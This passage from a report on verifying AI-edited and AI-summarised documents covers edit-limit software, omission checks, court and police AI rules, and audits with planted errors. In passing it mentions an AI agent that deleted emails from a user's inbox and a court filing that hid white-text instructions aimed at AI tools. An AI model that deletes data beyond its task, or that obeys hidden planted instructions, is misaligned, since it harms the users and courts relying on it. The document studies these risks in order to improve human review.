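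The comparison favours RevGuard because many of the planted faults broke the kinds of rule that edit contracts contain, and the other methods never received those rules. Still, it is good evidence that a document can be damaged even when its edits merge cleanly.

The stress test was formally inconclusive. Chen and colleagues had committed in advance to a standard that required every reviewed edit contract to be set up properly, and one of the 180 was not. The reviewing model twice output a request to protect a fragment that wasn't in the file, so the system stopped before any editing began, and no damage was done. A repaired version then set up all 48 of its contracts, but the original error never recurred during those runs, so they didn't really test the repair.

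#### What the limits don't cover

RevGuard can't check whether an edit is correct. In one run, the agent was supposed to change a heading but changed the same words in a nearby comment instead. The edit stayed within the line limit and damaged no protected fragment, so the preview accepted it. The preview could also accept an edit that deleted a sentence if nobody had listed that sentence as protected and the change was small enough.

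The trials covered only small edits to LaTeX files, and "zero faults" refers only to the faults the researchers planted. The method would also help little with the payment table, where almost all the wording should change. Chen and colleagues had not released the software when they wrote the paper, but a short program can imitate its main checks on a single file by counting the changed lines and searching for the sentences that must stay unchanged.

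### Checking a summary

A good summary repeats little of its source word for word, so looking for exact matches hardly works. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested checks on 80 pairs of summaries in which one covered a chosen fact and the other omitted it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, searching for the fact's exact wording scored 0.51, and measuring how many of the fact's words appeared scored 0.61.

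Their own method changes a fact in the source instead of searching the summary for it. For example, it might replace "three quarters" with "two thirds" in the source, then measure the drop in the probability that a model assigns to the summary. The drop should be larger if the summary contains the fact. The method scored 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model, but harmless rewording of the source also affects the probability, and adjusting for that lowered the scores to about 0.6. The checks people can use today are slower.

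#### Required items

The most useful check starts with a list of required items, made from the source before anyone looks at the summary. The checker then considers each item separately and decides whether it is in the summary and correct.

Asking a model judge about each fact separately helps more than giving it a list of facts. When Fox and colleagues gave a judge the list but still asked for one overall score, it became only slightly better at telling damaged clinical notes from intact ones. The list accounted for about a third of the total improvement, and requiring a verdict on every fact accounted for the rest.

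The list should also be short. When the researchers flagged notes for missing less important facts as well as critical ones, the share of notes with an omission that they caught rose from about 25% to 59%. But the share of intact notes wrongly flagged also rose, from about 3% to 36%, because good notes leave out many minor details. A single prompt that did the whole job cost about five US cents per note. Running the steps separately cost up to ten times as much, but showed which fact was missing, so a reader could go straight to it.

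A question should specify where the item belongs, because both versions usually missed an omission when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, "Does the interest row contain the exception for disputed sums?" is better than "Does the table mention disputed sums?"

#### Links to the source

Links from a summary to its source help readers find errors. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had 20 people answer questions about medical notes using GPT-4 summaries, with and without links from each phrase to its source passage. When the summary contained an error that affected the question, 12.5% of answers were correct without links and 70% with them. When the summary was accurate, the figures were 75% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

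A model made the links, and some were wrong. Experts reviewed 159 and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off and 12 incorrect.

A reader looking for omissions needs links from the source to the summary. In this design, holding down a key highlights every source passage that the summary covers. Any unhighlighted passage is either missing from the summary or lacks a link, so the manufacturer could check those passages for exceptions. This seems promising, but the study tested only errors in what the summaries contained.

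Links don't necessarily save time. Experts took 10 to 25 minutes to check and correct each summary, although a typical source had only 300 words. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, doctors with access to summaries did not answer questions about patients' records significantly faster, though 87.5% thought the summaries would speed up their work. Some ignored an entire summary after noticing what seemed to be a small mistake. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* recommends treating such summaries as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for reading the record.

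#### Questions answered from both texts

Another check is to answer the same questions from the source and from the summary. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) proposes treating two documents as equivalent if the same questions get consistent answers from both, and arranging the questions from general to detailed. For the supply contract, a general question might be "What happens if the buyer pays late?" More detailed questions would be "What rate of interest applies?" and "Which late sums are exempt?" If the manufacturer can answer only the general question from the summary, they can see how much detail is missing and decide whether it matters.

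Three model sessions can help a person check a summary of a contract. The first writes questions from the contract alone. The second answers them using only the contract, the third answers them using only the summary, and the person reads the answers that differ. Because the questions come from the contract, the person doesn't need to know in advance about an exception the summary omits. The third session should answer "not stated" when it can't find an answer, because a model may otherwise fill the gap from its knowledge of other contracts. The check takes a few minutes of reading and misses whatever the questions don't cover.

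### Choosing a check

The costs below are rough estimates for the 200-clause contract or a one-page summary of it.

| Check | What it prevents or catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | Permanent loss of the source | Every error in the output | Seconds |
| List what must survive | Disputes and guesses about what to keep | Anything not on the list | A few minutes |
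| Split the work | Large losses from one bad response | Links between the parts | Several requests instead of one |
| Targeted edit or program | Damage to text that the model doesn't rewrite | A wrong match, or a second place that needs the change | Little or none |
| Count items and compare labels | Missing clauses, rows and sections | Changes inside an item | Seconds, once the program exists |
| Compare names, dates and numbers | Changed or missing values | Swapped values, changes to other words | Seconds, plus false alarms |
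| Compare unchanged passages exactly | Any change to their text | Errors in the requested edit, lost formatting | Seconds, once the program exists |
| Read a marked-up difference | Unrequested changes after a small edit | Single words in a heavy rewrite | Minutes for a small edit, hours for a rewrite |
| Round trip | Losses in a conversion | Gaps that the return trip fills | A second conversion |
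| Edit contract, as in RevGuard | Changes to other files or protected text, oversized edits | Small errors within the limits | Setting up the software, then cents per edit |
| Look up each source item | Most omissions and alterations, in any output | Whatever a tired checker overlooks | Hours by hand, cents with a less reliable model |
| Links to the source | Unsupported or altered statements | Omissions, unless the links also run from the source | Minutes per summary |
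| Questions answered from both texts | Missing facts that a question covers | Facts that no question covers | Three model runs and a few minutes |

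## What organisations can require

A full check of the payment table costs £60 and saves the manufacturer £180 on average. But suppose the accounts department has to do the check, and the manufacturer traces only one mistake in ten back to that department. The check then costs the department £60 and saves it £18 on average, so skipping it looks sensible to the department.

The mismatch is worse when the harm falls on an outsider. In 2024 KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported on police officers who use a model to draft reports from body-camera audio. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told the station that a police report "plays a really central role in decisions that change people's lives". The officer saves time, but a sentence missing from the report may hurt the suspect. Saving time for one person can also create work for another. Mach (2026) reports in *GenAI is changing how self-represented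 parties engage with Canada’s courts* that judges find filings cleaner and more numerous than before, and find that they themselves have more to verify.

Delay weakens the incentive further, because the missing exception costs nothing until the buyer disputes an invoice, perhaps a year later. By then the clerk may have changed jobs, and whoever pays the interest may assume that the contract required it.

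### Why public records undercount omissions

Most publicised failures of AI in court are fabrications. Slaw's *Canadian Courts and Generative AI*, a column in a legal magazine, mentions a British Columbia case from December 2023 involving fake precedents. Courtready.ca, a Canadian organisation, tracks cases with invented citations. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judge had allegedly cited a non-existent Supreme Court case in a decision involving a $120 million judgment. Lee's *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026) treats the judge's use of AI as fact, but CBA National's *Evolving use and misuse* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed it.

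Anyone can expose an invented court case by searching for it, and the opposing lawyer has a good reason to try, but exposing an omission takes the source document and a reason to reread it. The omission by Summer Yue's AI agent became public because emails visibly disappeared from her inbox. If the agent had instead lost an instruction to copy in a colleague, nobody would have written about it.

Fabrications are easier to notice than omissions, so the public record could easily show more fabrications even where omissions are more common. In the Davis trial of an AI scribe, doctors found omissions in 18% of the notes they assessed and fabrications in 11.5%. If half of the notes with a fabrication eventually came to light but only one in 50 of those with an omission (both rates are invented), the public record for 1,000 notes would show about 58 with fabrications and 4 with omissions. The real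 detection rates are unknown, and many omissions are harmless, so nobody can correct the public count by scaling it up. An organisation that wants to know its own omission rate has to check its AI's output for omissions.

### What courts require of judges

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, issued new AI guidelines on 20 October 2026 to replace its 2024 edition. Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, describes three categories of use:

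| Category | Examples | Check required |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Organising documents, chronologies of uncontested facts, summaries, improving the style of the judge's own text | Summaries need checking afterwards |
| High risk | Finding inconsistencies in evidence, suggesting ranges for sentences or damages, translating draft reasons | Independent verification |
| Prohibited | Deciding questions of fact or law, assessing credibility, deciding guilt or sentence, putting court documents into tools outside the court's control | Not applicable |

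These categories mostly follow how close a task is to the judge's decision, which is a poor guide to how often a model will get it wrong. Improving the style of a text is a permitted use, yet Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of more than half the scientific findings it rewrote as news. The Slaw column gives the example of a tool that replaces "reasonable" with "fair", which could change a legal test. Judges who wrote the original can compare the two versions in minutes, but they can't check a summary of somebody else's evidence as easily.

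Vernier reports that summaries need a later check. Judges have to start from the evidence to find an omission, but Vernier does not report whether they are required to.

The Slaw column, which is undated and responds to earlier court guidance, argues that courts are too quick to treat such "assistive" uses as low-risk. A reviewer will catch a gross error but may miss a subtle one. For example, a doctor will remember whether a patient claimed to have seen an alien, but perhaps not whether the pain began in the foot or the calf. The column suggests that judges check the recording or an official transcript for any testimony they intend to rely on, but concedes that errors in the record of other testimony could still affect a judge's view of a witness. The suggestion leaves a serious gap for omissions, because a judge can't plan to rely on testimony that the summary left out.

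Some courts avoid the problem by treating a summary as a way to find things. According to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria*, judges there may use approved tools to produce summaries, but these don't replace reading or listening to the evidence. Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* reports that one Canadian court lets law clerks use AI-written case summaries to navigate a judgment but doesn't let them cite the summaries. Victoria's rule comes closest to requiring a comparison with the source, since the judge has to know the evidence anyway, but it also gives up much of the time that a summary could save.

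Quebec's courts set stricter limits in September 2026. Lee explains that judges there may use AI to rephrase or translate their own text and to find information in specified sources, but not to characterise or analyse facts. That arguably rules out many factual summaries, because choosing which facts to include is a kind of analysis.

Under the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, individual judges usually don't have to disclose that they used AI, just as they don't have to disclose that they used a law clerk. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, adds that courts should be able to explain how their systems have been "evaluated, approved, governed and secured". The comparison with clerks is reasonable, since judges have long worked from other people's memos. But a party who doesn't know that a judge used a model's summary has no reason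 to ask what it omitted.

### What a signature covers

California has detailed rules for police reports drafted with AI. Senate Bill 524, signed on 10 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers tools such as Draft One, which the Fresno police use. Draft One transcribes and summarises body-camera audio to draft a report, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025).

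Every page of such a report must name the program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence," as quoted in LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). The officer must also sign to verify that they have read the report and that its facts are correct, according to *Tell Governor Newsom Rein in AI Police Reports*, a campaign page by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The department must keep the first draft for as long as the final report. It must also keep an audit trail linking the report to the original footage or audio, according to Vince's *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines* (2025).

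The first draft lets a defence lawyer see which words the officer wrote and which the computer did. But if the model left out a suspect's request for a lawyer and the officer didn't notice, the request will be missing from both the first draft and the final report, and only the recording would reveal the omission. Draft One works from audio, so anything that happened in silence, such as a suspect raising both hands, will probably be missing from the draft unless somebody mentioned it aloud.

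An officer could truthfully sign either report, because every fact in it is correct. None of these accounts mentions a duty to replay the footage before signing. EFF (2025) appears to attribute to Utah a requirement that officers certify they checked the report for accuracy, which has the same weakness. California's audit trail makes a later comparison possible, but the defence then has to do it.

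Replaying every recording would use up much of the time the tool saves. It would be quicker to have the officer check only a short list of items against the recording, such as injuries, requests for a lawyer and consent to a search. By signing, the officer would then confirm that the report leaves out none of these items, as well as that its statements are accurate.

A doctor's signature on an AI-drafted note is also weak evidence that the note is complete, because the doctor may be checking it from memory hours after the visit, as in the Davis trial. Clinicians leave things out of notes they write themselves, so a signature on those is weak evidence too. A hospital could ask doctors to confirm drugs, doses, allergies and planned tests while the patient is still in the room and both of them remember the conversation. If privacy rules allow, it could also keep recordings long enough to audit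 some of the notes.

### Sorting tasks and naming a reviewer

The Superior Court of Quebec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* limits the court's AI pilot to "previously identified tasks". A company can do the same. A manufacturer, for example, might allow unchecked summaries for internal notes, require a software comparison of every figure in a price list, and have a second person compare contract terms with the source.

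Organisations should sort tasks by error rate and by how well the results can be checked, as well as by potential harm. A mistake in moving a contract into a new template could do great harm, but a program can confirm in seconds that the wording survived. A mistake in summarising a customer's complaint may do less harm, yet the summary may need more of a person's time to check.

Naming the person who signs off helps with the incentive problem, because the company can trace a mistake to whoever approved the table. The sign-off should record what that person did. An auditor can test "I looked for every exception in clauses 7 to 12", but "reviewed" is too vague to test. Naming reviewers doesn't give them more time, though, and it has little effect on incentives if nobody discovers the mistakes.

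Reviewers also need the source beside the output. Links to the source helped readers of medical summaries overcome errors in the text. This supports keeping the contract attached to the table, though it doesn't show that readers would find the missing exception.

### Audits and planted errors

An organisation can collect evidence much faster than one employee. Suppose the manufacturer grows and its staff produce 500 payment tables a month. Checking them all at 40 minutes each would take 333 hours and cost £30,000. Checking a random sample of 25 would take about 17 hours and cost £1,500.

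In a year, the auditors would check 300 tables. If 3.5% of the signed tables had a serious loss and the auditors caught 90% of them, they would find about nine, which is too few to compare individual reviewers but enough to show that signed tables aren't reliably complete. The auditors should choose tables after sign-off and work from the contract, with a list of what each table had to keep.

To estimate how many losses its auditors miss, a company can plant known errors. Someone deletes an exception from some correct tables, changes a figure in others, and mixes the altered tables into the ordinary work. The share of planted errors that the auditors catch is the detection rate, which the company needs to decide whether a check is worth its cost.

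The best precedent for testing reviewers is the experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which doctors missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. A company might get a very different result with its own documents, so it's worth running its own test. The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 6 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. If they catch 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 21% to 40%. Omissions and wrong figures need separate totals.

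A planted error could end up in a real payment, so the company should plant errors in copies of old tables and use software to stop those copies from leaving the department. Staff who know about the test may read more carefully than usual. This makes the result a poor estimate of how they worked before, but the extra care is a benefit for as long as the tests continue.

### Retesting after an update

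The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines recommended a pilot before full use and periodic reassessment as tools evolve, according to Torys' *AI will not be judging you*. Periodic tests may come too late, because a supplier can change the model between them. An update can make a product worse at a particular job, as the comparison of GPT 5 with GPT 5.1 showed.

A company could keep 100 of its own contracts, each with a list of items the output must include, and run them through the system again whenever the model or the software around it changes. A rise from 5% to 15% in the share of outputs missing a required item would probably be obvious, but a rise to 7% could easily be chance. The company could also require advance notice of model changes as a condition of buying the product.

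These measures cover only the tools that an organisation knows about. In CBA National, the law professor Amy Salyzyn describes "shadow AI", the use of tools that an organisation hasn't approved or doesn't know about. She suspects that a growing number of Canadian judges use AI without their colleagues' knowledge. A strict review rule could increase shadow AI if staff can avoid the paperwork by not mentioning that they used a model.

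### Whether review becomes a formality

Critics of human review argue that people will sign whatever the model produces. They can point to the doctors who missed most of the planted errors, and to reports of doctors who have grown tired of software alerts. People are better at noticing something that looks wrong than a missing clause, which leaves no visible gap. In August 2026, CBA National reports, a judge in Connecticut noticed a strange amount of white space in a court filing and found instructions to AI tools hidden there in white text.

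Other evidence shows reviewers doing substantial work. Doctors changed nearly a third of the text in model-written hospital summaries. Checking was slow for the Ubuntu technical writer and for the experts who corrected linked medical summaries. But these people were taking part in studies or running their own trial, and most employees have other work waiting. Careful review is possible, but it can turn into a formality because it is slow.

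A full check of a payment table takes 40 minutes, so a reviewer who receives ten tables a day would need six hours and 40 minutes to check them all. If the manager allows one hour but requires a full check of every table, the reviewer will sign off all ten with very little checking. In the same hour, the reviewer could fully check one table chosen at random and spend two minutes on each of the others, looking only for exceptions to the interest rule. The company could also record how long each review takes. If staff regularly sign off 40-minute checks after six minutes, the manager has to allow more time or require less checking.
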